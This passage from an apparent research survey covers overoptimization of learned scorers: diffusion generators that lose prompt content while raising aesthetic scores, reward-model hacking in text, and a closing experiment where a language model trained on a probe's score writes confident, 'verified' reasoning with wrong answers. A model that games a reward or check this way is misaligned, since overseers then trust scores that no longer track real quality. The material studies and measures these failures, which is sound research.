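All these translation metrics retrain their encoders. LAION's aesthetic predictor instead keeps CLIP's features frozen and fits only a linear layer to people's ratings of images. This makes it the closest large-scale equivalent to a probe of human judgment that someone has optimized against.

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, often 50. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws the next image from a normal distribution around that prediction. The probability of each step is therefore easy to calculate. DDPO, the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues, treats every step as an action and gives all of them credit for the finished image. Leaving out some refinements, it changes the generator's weights $\theta$ in the direction

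$$\sum_t\big(r(x_0)-\bar r\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c),$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $x_t$ is the image with $t$ steps left, $r(x_0)$ is the finished image's score and $\bar r$ is the average score for that prompt. Steps that led to a score above the average become more probable.

Direct backpropagation, which Clark and colleagues use in a method called DRaFT, follows the predictor's gradient instead. If $h$ is the CLIP embedding of the finished image and $w$ is the predictor's weight vector, the gradient is

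$$\nabla_\theta r=w^{\top}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}.$$

The last factor describes how the generator's weights affect the image. The middle one describes how changing each pixel affects CLIP's features, even when people can't see the change or don't care about it. The probe is linear, but the optimizer's gradient also passes through the frozen network below it, so the optimizer can exploit that network's weaknesses. Attacks that raise CLIP scores with faint noise follow the same gradient.

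*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two results of over-optimization: semantic collapse, where the images no longer show what the prompt asked for, and diversity collapse, where they all look alike. In its comparison, DRaFT and another gradient method reached high aesthetic scores, but both alignment with the prompt and diversity fell sharply. DDPO didn't reach comparable aesthetic scores.

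*Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* documents semantic collapse most clearly. The generator was optimized by backpropagation against a small network trained on CLIP embeddings to imitate the LAION predictor. At four points during training, a vision-language model checked whether 400 images showed the animal named in their prompt. This check had agreed perfectly with human evaluators on ordinary Stable Diffusion images. The table counts an image's aesthetic score as zero if the animal was missing.

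| Stage | Images missing the animal | Average adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 0 of 400 | 5.79 |
| First checkpoint | 0 of 400 | 6.23 |
| Second checkpoint | 0 of 400 | 6.87 |
| Third checkpoint | 50 of 400 | 6.48 |
| Fourth checkpoint | 389 of 400 | 0.20 |

Optimization seems to have worked up to the second checkpoint. At the third, the images that still showed their animal had an average aesthetic score of about 7.4, so someone judging by that score alone would have had reason to continue training. By the next checkpoint, almost none of the images matched their prompts.

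Optimization can also produce bad images by failing to raise the score. In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts, with HPSv2, a model of human preferences between images, as the reward. DDPO produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes pure noise. HPSv2 correctly gave these images lower scores, with the average falling from 0.269 to 0.246 on prompts from the training set. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, because each prompt appeared too rarely to give a good estimate of its average score.

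Generators with the same aesthetic score can also produce very different images. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared generators whose images all scored about 7. The images from DDPO and from another backpropagation method had become uniform in style, background and lighting, while their own method's images were more varied and more faithful to unfamiliar prompts such as "Four wolves in the park". They also found that updating DDPO more often made it learn faster but lose more quality by other measures.

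### Penalties for leaving the base model

A KL penalty is the usual protection against both kinds of collapse. Deng and colleagues' method, PRDP, builds it into the training target. Under a penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each output's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so for two images $a$ and $b$ made from the same prompt it must satisfy

$$\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b)}=\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}.$$

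PRDP generates pairs of images and trains the generator to make the two sides of the equation equal. It applies the equation to the whole sequence of denoising steps because the probability of a finished image is too hard to compute. This training does not push the generator to favour one image over another by more than the equation requires.

Deng and colleagues tested this on the LAION predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, scoring 512 images in each of 250 rounds. DDPO, which had no penalty, ended up producing similar images for every animal. PRDP with a penalty weight of 0.1 did the same and reached higher scores than DDPO. With a weight of 10, PRDP still raised the aesthetic score well above the base model's, and its images continued to match their prompts.

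The weight of 10 doesn't carry over to other methods. Deng and colleagues' code averages the logarithms over the 50 denoising steps instead of summing them, so the penalty is much weaker than the formula implies for the same weight. The conservative fine-tuning study used a KL penalty with a weight of 1 throughout the run in which 389 of 400 images lost their subject. Anyone using a penalty has to find a suitable weight by checking the images.

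Deng and colleagues checked theirs with HPSv2 and PickScore, another model of people's preferences. Both take the prompt as an input, so they can detect when an animal it mentions is missing from the image. But both are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, and the LAION predictor also uses CLIP features, so they may share some of the predictor's errors, as related translation metrics do.

A KL penalty discourages images that the generator would rarely have made. It doesn't discourage images on which the scorer has little data. To cover that case, the conservative fine-tuning study also subtracts an estimate of the scorer's uncertainty from the reward. One version trains four scorers on different resamplings of the data and uses the lowest of their scores. Another estimates the uncertainty from the features, as Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion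 Models*, also do. For a linear scorer on features $h$, the estimate is proportional to

$$\sqrt{h^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}h},$$

up to a maximum, where $\Sigma$ is the sum of $hh^{\top}$ over the labelled examples and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Suppose there are only two features, and the labelled examples add up to 10,000 along the first and 100 along the second. Ignoring $\lambda$, an example of length 1 has an uncertainty of 0.01 if it lies along the first feature and 0.1 if it lies along the second. So the penalty is larger in directions where people have labelled less.

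This would be easy to add to any linear probe, but its guarantee assumes that the true ratings are a linear function of the features plus noise. If a picture of near-random pixels has the same CLIP features as a beautiful photograph, the formula gives both the same low uncertainty.

In the image experiment, the conservative version did better than the ordinary one when the researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method. The LAION predictor supplied the training labels and, together with the check for the animal, also served as the measure of true quality. The result therefore shows that a copy of the predictor can survive optimization when judged by the original, but it provides little evidence about whether the original would survive optimization when judged by people.

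Uehara and colleagues assume that new labels are available, so they use the same uncertainty in the opposite way. They add it to the reward so that the generator explores images on which the scorer is unsure, then collect ratings for those images and retrain the scorer. KL penalties keep each round close to both the original generator and the previous one. If the scorer overrated some kind of image, that kind would get a corrected label as soon as the generator started to produce it. For evaluative judgments, people have to rate new images in every round, which is why the method tries to use as few labels as possible.

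### Higher scores without collapse

Recent methods reach high aesthetic scores with much less damage. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents DAV, a method that alternates between searching for high-scoring images and training the generator on them. During the search, the generator draws several candidates at each denoising step and favours those that seem likely to lead to a high score. The training penalizes the generator for giving a low probability to any of the images found, so it preserves more variety than ordinary reinforcement learning, which can succeed by producing one kind of image repeatedly.

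The table gives results for the LAION predictor. Diversity is the average perceptual difference between images. ImageReward is a separate model, trained on human preferences, that also takes the prompt into account. TDPO is Zhang and colleagues' method without its final refinement.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
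| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |
| DAV plus search | 9.18 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

DAS, a search method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged, reached the same aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22, but its images were as diverse as the base model's and had a higher ImageReward, while DRaFT's ImageReward fell to 0.19. Optimizing against the same probe to the same score therefore gave very different results. The figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before Lee and colleagues judged that overoptimization had begun, so the comparison doesn't exaggerate those methods' failures. But the figures vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation in ImageReward of 1.01 for DDPO and 0.64 for DRaFT.

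TDPO produced the least diverse images in this comparison, although Zhang and colleagues had found that their methods produced more varied images than DDPO. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they stopped training at different points and Zhang and colleagues compared example images by eye. Still, another group should probably test a method before we accept that it prevents collapse.

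Kang and colleagues follow the predictor's gradient, as DRaFT does, but add a KL penalty and update one denoising step at a time. They also give less weight to early steps, which have little influence on the finished image. In their tests, this method raised the aesthetic score while limiting both kinds of collapse.

The LAION predictor's score of 9.18 in the table is close to the maximum of 10 in the ratings it was trained on. The ImageReward score stayed at the base model's level, so the images still seem to match their prompts. But ImageReward is a model of human preferences, so its score might be expected to rise if people found the images as attractive as 9.18 implies. ImageReward may give little weight to beauty, or the LAION predictor may now overrate the images, and the scores alone can't show which.

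### A case that people confirmed

The most favourable evidence comes from *GANalyze*, a 2019 study by Lore Goetschalckx and colleagues. They used a generator that turns a vector $z$ into a realistic picture, and a separate network that predicts how memorable a picture is. They learned a direction $\theta$ such that moving from $z$ to $z+\alpha\theta$ changed the predicted memorability by an amount that depended on $\alpha$. This visibly changed the picture, for example by making the main object larger.

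In a memory experiment, people were more likely to remember pictures that the method had altered to be more memorable, so optimizing predicted memorability also increased actual memorability. The researchers also applied the method to aesthetics and emotional valence, which are closer to evaluative judgment, but their main test with people was on memory. Memory is easier to check than taste because an experimenter can count correct answers without asking for opinions.

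The search in *GANalyze* was very restricted. It used one direction for all the pictures, so it couldn't find a separate weakness in the predictor for each picture, and the generator kept the results fairly natural. DRaFT, by contrast, can adjust a whole network's weights to raise the score. *GANalyze* supports using a learned scorer to make small, shared changes, but it doesn't show what would happen under a stronger search.

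### What separates survivals from collapses

Whether the features are frozen doesn't seem to determine the outcome. BLEURT and COMET both fine-tune their encoders, but only one collapsed. The LAION predictor is linear on frozen features, and its results range from a loss of prompt content in DRaFT to apparent success in DAS.

Missing inputs explain more. The LAION predictor receives neither the prompt nor the other images, so its reward doesn't penalize losing the subject or the variety of the images, and these collapse first. But more inputs don't always help. When Yan and colleagues optimized against UniTE, BLEU fell by 32% if UniTE didn't receive the source text and by 39% if it did. An extra input can help only if the scorer has learned to penalize outputs that ignore it.

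How the optimizer reaches a high score seems to matter more than the score itself. PRDP trains towards the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the original model for its average score, and DAV's search phase aims for a version of that policy. Among images with the same score, this policy keeps the original model's proportions. DDPO and DRaFT have no KL penalty in their basic forms, so they can reach the same average by making one type of image repeatedly. This would explain why DAS and DRaFT differed so much at the same score of 7.22.

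Keeping the search modest doesn't guarantee an improvement, as the 128 translations show. Gemini's greedy translations already had few fluency errors, so selecting for fluency could improve them only a little, and the metric's mistakes about accuracy mattered more. A scorer needs to judge the differences between good outputs accurately, and a test set that mixes good and bad outputs may not measure whether it does.

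Combining several scorers helped with translations, most clearly when the scorers made different mistakes. Researchers have tried the same remedy on reward models for text. For images, it would make sense to combine the LAION predictor with a model that takes the prompt as input, and Deng and colleagues trained a generator on a weighted sum of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION score. The sum rose on every set of unfamiliar prompts, in one case from 2.89 to 3.21. But they were optimizing this sum, so its rise doesn't show whether the combination avoided errors that all three scorers share.

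The image collapses don't show whether the linear probe itself makes bad predictions. When a generator ignores "dog" and produces a beautiful landscape, the predictor may be right that people would find it beautiful, and the reward fails because it leaves out the prompt. BLEURT's 0.87 for a hotel review is a different kind of failure, since people would disagree with that score. To find out which kind affects the LAION predictor, researchers could mix the DRaFT and DAS images that both average 7.22 with unoptimized images of similar score, then show them to people without the prompts and ask for the same kind of ratings that trained the predictor. If the optimized images got lower ratings, the probe would have lost accuracy under optimization. The comparisons of optimized images described here can't answer this because they rely on other learned scorers.

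## Overoptimization of reward models for text

Researchers have shown heavily optimized text to people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired labelers to read Reddit posts and choose the better of two summaries. They trained a reward model on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to score highly on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model.

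After moderate optimization against the reward model, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy wrote summaries that labelers preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a reward model by training policies on an earlier version of it with different KL penalties. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but with more optimization, labelers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with labelers' preferences.

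The most heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of 250 nats, summarized a post by a man who wants to learn gymnastics. Its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Most of its other summaries follow the same pattern, with somebody "stubbornly" doing something, three question marks, a misspelled complaint about negative effects and a plea for help. They still give the gist of their posts.

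The final policies were much closer to their starting models, at 14 and 18 nats. For the larger one, Stiennon and colleagues measured how often the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeler on pairs of summaries written by the same policy. It agreed on 69.7% of pairs before optimization and 62.3% after. But agreement between two labelers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%. The summaries had probably become harder to tell apart, and the reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. This test can't detect a fault that all of a policy's summaries share, because both summaries in a pair would have it. The comparisons with human-written summaries can detect such a fault, and the policy did well on them.

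### The shape of the curve

With a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of labelers, Gao and colleagues could measure the curve in much more detail. They fitted these formulas to the gold model's scores:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and $R$ is the rise in the average gold score, in standard deviations. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ is how fast the improvement diminishes.

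The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With illustrative values of $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, and the gain is 0.8 standard deviations. With 60,000 samples, the gain falls to 0.53. Halving $\beta$ would double the gain at the peak and move the peak to 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000.

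For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, this gives a KL divergence of $d^2\approx20$ nats. If $\beta$ were only 10% lower, it would be 35 nats, so a small error in the fitted constants can cause a large error in the predicted stopping point.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so they tolerated more optimization. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but repeating the same 2,000 four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

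The averages are smooth, but results for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model's top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Its top answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Few people would rate the pothole answer above "A sponge", so the gold model has faults too. The experiment can't detect faults that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models.

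A similar curve appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy straight from comparisons, so the reward is only implicit in the policy's probabilities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these policies' win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

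The newest scaling law describes how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each reward model they trained, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score. The gain at this peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

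If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 25%. Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the KL limit should grow as $\log M$, so ten times the data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimization. They haven't yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

### Does held-out accuracy predict the result?

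Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data. If this held generally, developers could choose a scorer by its held-out results alone.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different fractions of the labels flipped, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. They then measured the share of the possible gain in true reward that a policy achieved when it optimized one of the other models instead. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for language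 models.

Wen and colleagues describe the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the results of optimizing against it as weak, and reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results. The experiment may even overstate how well accuracy predicts results, because flipping labels at random adds errors with no pattern, while real reward models also differ in systematic biases that an optimizer can exploit.

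Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They tested 113 reward models on it, then used each one to choose the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, so accuracy is a good predictor of how well a reward model performs under this mild kind of selection.

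Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies on 17 of the reward models. The worst reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark did about equally well. Some of the top scorers barely helped because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which amounts to stopping early with knowledge of the true quality. The comparison therefore wouldn't show whether some reward models would have failed sooner or more badly with further training.

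Other studies also find that accuracy poorly predicts training results once all the reward models being compared are good. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies. *R-Align* (2026) looks at reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. Their accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and correlated with training results at only 0.37. A stricter score, which also counts whether the reasoning is sound, correlated at 0.95. This suggests that some reward models were picking the right answer for the wrong reasons, which would help on a fixed test but not on new outputs.

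Benchmarks that test whether a reward model can predict individual users' preferences are worse at predicting the results of optimizing against it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose ranking of reward models has a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-n results and 0.37 with their ranking by PPO results. For two earlier benchmarks, the rank correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

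### Accurate scores that are too close together

A scorer can also be perfectly accurate and still be a poor reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, attribute this to low reward variance, which means the score varies little among the outputs the policy is likely to produce for a prompt.

Reinforcement learning makes an output more or less likely according to how far its reward is from the average. Suppose a scorer gives every good answer 0.51 and every bad answer 0.49. It ranks them perfectly, but its rewards are 40 times closer together than those of a scorer that gives 0.9 and 0.1, so each update has much less effect. Multiplying all the rewards by 40 would fix this example, but rescaling wouldn't help if the scorer already used most of its range on answers that the policy almost never writes.

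Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to increases in true quality as well as in the reward model's score.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using the reward model ArmoRM as a stand-in for true quality. One scorer ranked every pair of answers as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. True quality rose much more slowly with this scorer than with reward models that ranked only about two thirds of the policy's answers correctly. In the first two epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

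After one epoch of training, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, but Razin and colleagues compared only a handful of reward models, including the one built to be accurate but slow to optimize.

These results are mainly about how fast policies improve. In longer runs, the policies trained on imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse. High variance also doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in true quality. For best-of-n, variance doesn't matter, because only the order of the scores affects which response is chosen.

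Reward variance matters when the reward in reinforcement learning is a probe's probability rather than its logit. High-scoring outputs then get nearly equal rewards, so the policy learns slowly from the real differences between them.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs and on the policy's own outputs

A benchmark usually consists of fixed pairs of answers from various models. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's answers, which change with every update. Its accuracy during training can be quite different from its accuracy on the benchmark.

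Razin and colleagues produced such differences deliberately by training five reward models on the same prompts but varying the share of training pairs that came from the initial policy. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers.

| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
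| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

A fixed UltraFeedback test would rank the first reward model highest, although it is the least accurate on the policy's answers, which it would have to judge. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Training on an even mix of UltraFeedback and on-policy pairs barely reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback and raised it by more than five points on the policy's answers.

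Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing on answers from the policy's own starting model didn't consistently improve predictions. The rank correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The studies may differ because of how they made their reward models. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped labels, which should make a reward model worse on answers from any source, so the choice of test set should matter little. Razin and colleagues' reward models were good at judging different sets of answers, and the choice of test set mattered a great deal.

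The quality of the test answers mattered more in Wen and colleagues' experiment. For best-of-n, the most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared one of the best answers with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards the top of the range. Using more answers per prompt also improved the predictions.

Even a test on the initial policy's outputs covers only the start of training. It may miss an exploit that appears after thousands of updates, so a developer has to keep testing on new outputs as the policy changes.

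### Linear heads on a fixed backbone

A reward model has a linear last step, called the head, and the rest of the network is its backbone. Training usually changes both, but some reward models keep the backbone fixed, as a probe does. ArmoRM has linear heads for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a small network that weights them according to the prompt. However, its backbone had already been trained on human preferences. SparseRM fits a small head to preference-related directions that a sparse autoencoder finds in a language model's activations.

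In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) measure how much information about answer quality a frozen reward model's features contain. Their benchmark, MRMBench, fits linear classifiers to these features for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and coherence. In the easier version of the test, the classifiers averaged 75.2% accuracy on the features of a baseline reward model that the team trained from LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-source preference data. They averaged 79.6% on the features of GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, another reward model built on the same chat model. The gap was largest for harmlessness, where accuracy was 80.4% with the baseline and 90.9% with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B. For the other five qualities, it was two to five points.

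Wang and colleagues also report that reward models with higher MRMBench accuracy tend to produce better policies under PPO. But PPO optimized each policy against the reward model's own score, not the output of the linear classifiers, so the result is about the quality of the features, not whether a probe stays accurate when optimized against.

No one seems to have trained a linear head and a fully fine-tuned reward model from the same backbone on the same labels, then tracked true quality as optimization against each one increases. The indirect evidence conflicts. Gao and colleagues' results on held-out loss suggest that the scorer that better predicts new comparisons, usually the fine-tuned one, would hold up better. Kumar and colleagues' image experiments suggest that frozen features would do better on unfamiliar inputs. Best-of-n would be an easy way to test this, since people would only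 need to compare the answers each scorer picks as n increases.

### Length as a shortcut

Length correlates with quality in many datasets, so a reward model can easily learn to use length as a proxy for quality. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping only posts with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Their reward model still favored longer summaries. When labelers edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time if the edit made it longer, but only 66.0% if the edit made it shorter. People preferred the edited version 88.6% and 76.2% of the time, respectively.

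The trained policies wrote longer summaries. At the larger model size, length accounted for about a third of their advantage over models trained only to imitate people. With length controlled for, labelers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time, so most of the improvement did not come from length.

Shortcuts can also have more influence on a reward model's rankings as the outputs improve. A smaller reward model agreed with labelers on 67.5% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning, and on 57.4% of pairs from the optimized policy. Its agreement with the rule "choose the longer one" rose from 59.5% to 62.0%. When two summaries are about equally good, the reward model has less difference in quality to detect, and a simple bias can decide the ranking.

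Gao and colleagues give a possible reason why this leads to overoptimization. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will eventually write answers that are too long. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would prefer short ones.

Correcting for length may not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests a length penalty on summaries. The penalty changed how the win rate depended on KL divergence, but it didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. Policies with fewer parameters or a smaller KL budget relied more on length.

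### Remedies that researchers have tested

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point but did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. Strengthening the penalty therefore affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier. The penalty did raise the reward model's score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

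This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, in which a policy with a KL penalty did far better than one without. The policy without a penalty had gone past the peak. A developer still has to find the peak, and the penalty's weight is a poor guide. When Stiennon and colleagues lowered the weight from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05, their policies ended up at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so halving the penalty moved the policy five times as far.

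Ensembles use disagreement between reward models as a warning sign. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2024), Thomas Coste and colleagues used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, to test two ensemble methods. One gave each answer the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average score. For best-of-n, these methods practically eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. For reinforcement learning, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

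Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that ensembles worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles failed to stop some exploits, because all the reward models made the same mistake. Several probes on one frozen network would have even more in common, so an ensemble of probes should probably use features from different networks.

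Collecting fresh labels on optimized outputs deals with the errors more directly. Stiennon and colleagues did this throughout their project. They trained their first reward model on about 10,800 comparisons, none of which involved optimized summaries. They trained the final ones on about 64,700, of which roughly 24,000 included at least one summary from a policy optimized against an earlier reward model. The reward model in their overoptimization experiment had about 9,000 such comparisons, so some relabelling didn't make it safe to optimize against without limit. They also changed the models and the total amount of data, so we can't tell how much the fresh labels contributed.

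Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of using a new reward model at each stage of training. If a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$, assuming that the constants stay the same and the distances add up. In the example with a peak at 20 nats, the gain at that point is 0.90 standard deviations with one reward model and 1.52 with two. The formula can't hold for arbitrarily many stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Adversarial training follows a similar plan, but finds the bad outputs with an automatic search.

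Relabelling also gets harder as the policy improves. If each labeler independently picks the better summary with the same probability, the agreement rates that Stiennon and colleagues measured imply that a labeler was right about 82% of the time before optimization and 73% after. A developer would therefore need more labels per pair to correct the reward model on the optimized summaries.

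## Training language models on probe scores

A probe on a language model's existing activations takes much less compute than a full reward model, and in 2026 two groups used such probes to train the model itself. One group predicted whether an arithmetic answer would be right, and the other predicted whether the model had properly dealt with a false claim, so neither was predicting what people like. The first experiment failed badly and the second largely succeeded, although the first group's probe was more accurate on held-out data.

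### A probe of correct arithmetic

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, used a number puzzle called Countdown. Each problem gives three or four small integers and a target, and the model has to write an equation that uses every number once and equals the target. For example, if the numbers are 97, 11 and 46 and the target is 62, one solution is 97 − 46 + 11. A short program can check any answer, so the experiment has an exact measure of true quality.

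They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters that had already learned the task from worked examples. They first trained it in the ordinary way, with the program's verdict as the reward, which raised its accuracy from 29% to 55%. They then fitted a linear probe to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, using a single hidden state from the end of its reasoning, just before it writes the answer.

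On held-out problems, the probe had an AUROC of 0.982. Using it to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%, a gain of 12.1 points. When the model gave only the half of its answers that the probe rated highest, 98% were right. A model three times as large gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.974 and a gain of 8.6 points from selection.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then used the probe's probability as the only reward. They recorded the program's verdicts but didn't use them in training. One run started from the model that had already been trained on those verdicts, and the other from the earlier model trained only on worked examples.

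| Step | First run: probe's score | First run: accuracy | Second run: probe's score | Second run: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57.2% | 0.47 | 29.8% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58.2% | 0.86 | 19.0% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 52.8% | 0.96 | 21.5% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 38.5% | 0.99 | 20.3% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32.1% | 0.99 | 16.6% |

In Gao and colleagues' curves, quality rises before it falls. Here it rose by a point at most, even though the same probe had found much better answers among 16 samples. This is probably because best-of-16 compares equations for a single problem, while training has to find something that raises the score on problems the policy hasn't seen. A writing style carries over to new problems more easily than a solution does.

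The KL penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse. Its weight was 0.001 and the reward couldn't vary by more than 1, so in principle the best policy under the penalty could make an output $e^{1000}$ times more probable.

Yeung and Ramaswamy kept the probe's weights fixed, but in every round they loaded the latest checkpoint as the model that supplied the probe's features. The policy could therefore raise its score by writing different text or by changing how it represented the same text.

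### Tidy reasoning with wrong answers

In at least the second run, much of the change was in the text. Yeung and Ramaswamy checked each output for seven marks of tidy reasoning, such as the phrase "step by step", numbered steps or a claim to have verified the answer. For the model trained on the program's verdicts, 15% of outputs had at least three marks, and the number of marks had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness. After the second run, every output had at least three, only 8% of outputs were correct, and the correlation was 0.03.

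Given the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and a target of 62, this policy wrote that it would analyse the problem step by step, then answered (97 − 11) − (46 − 97), which uses 97 twice and equals 137.

The correlation dropped partly because nearly all the outputs had the marks and nearly all were wrong, which left little variation to correlate. The wrong answers are better evidence, since 12.5% of them had at least three marks after training on the program's verdicts, compared with 100% after training on the probe.

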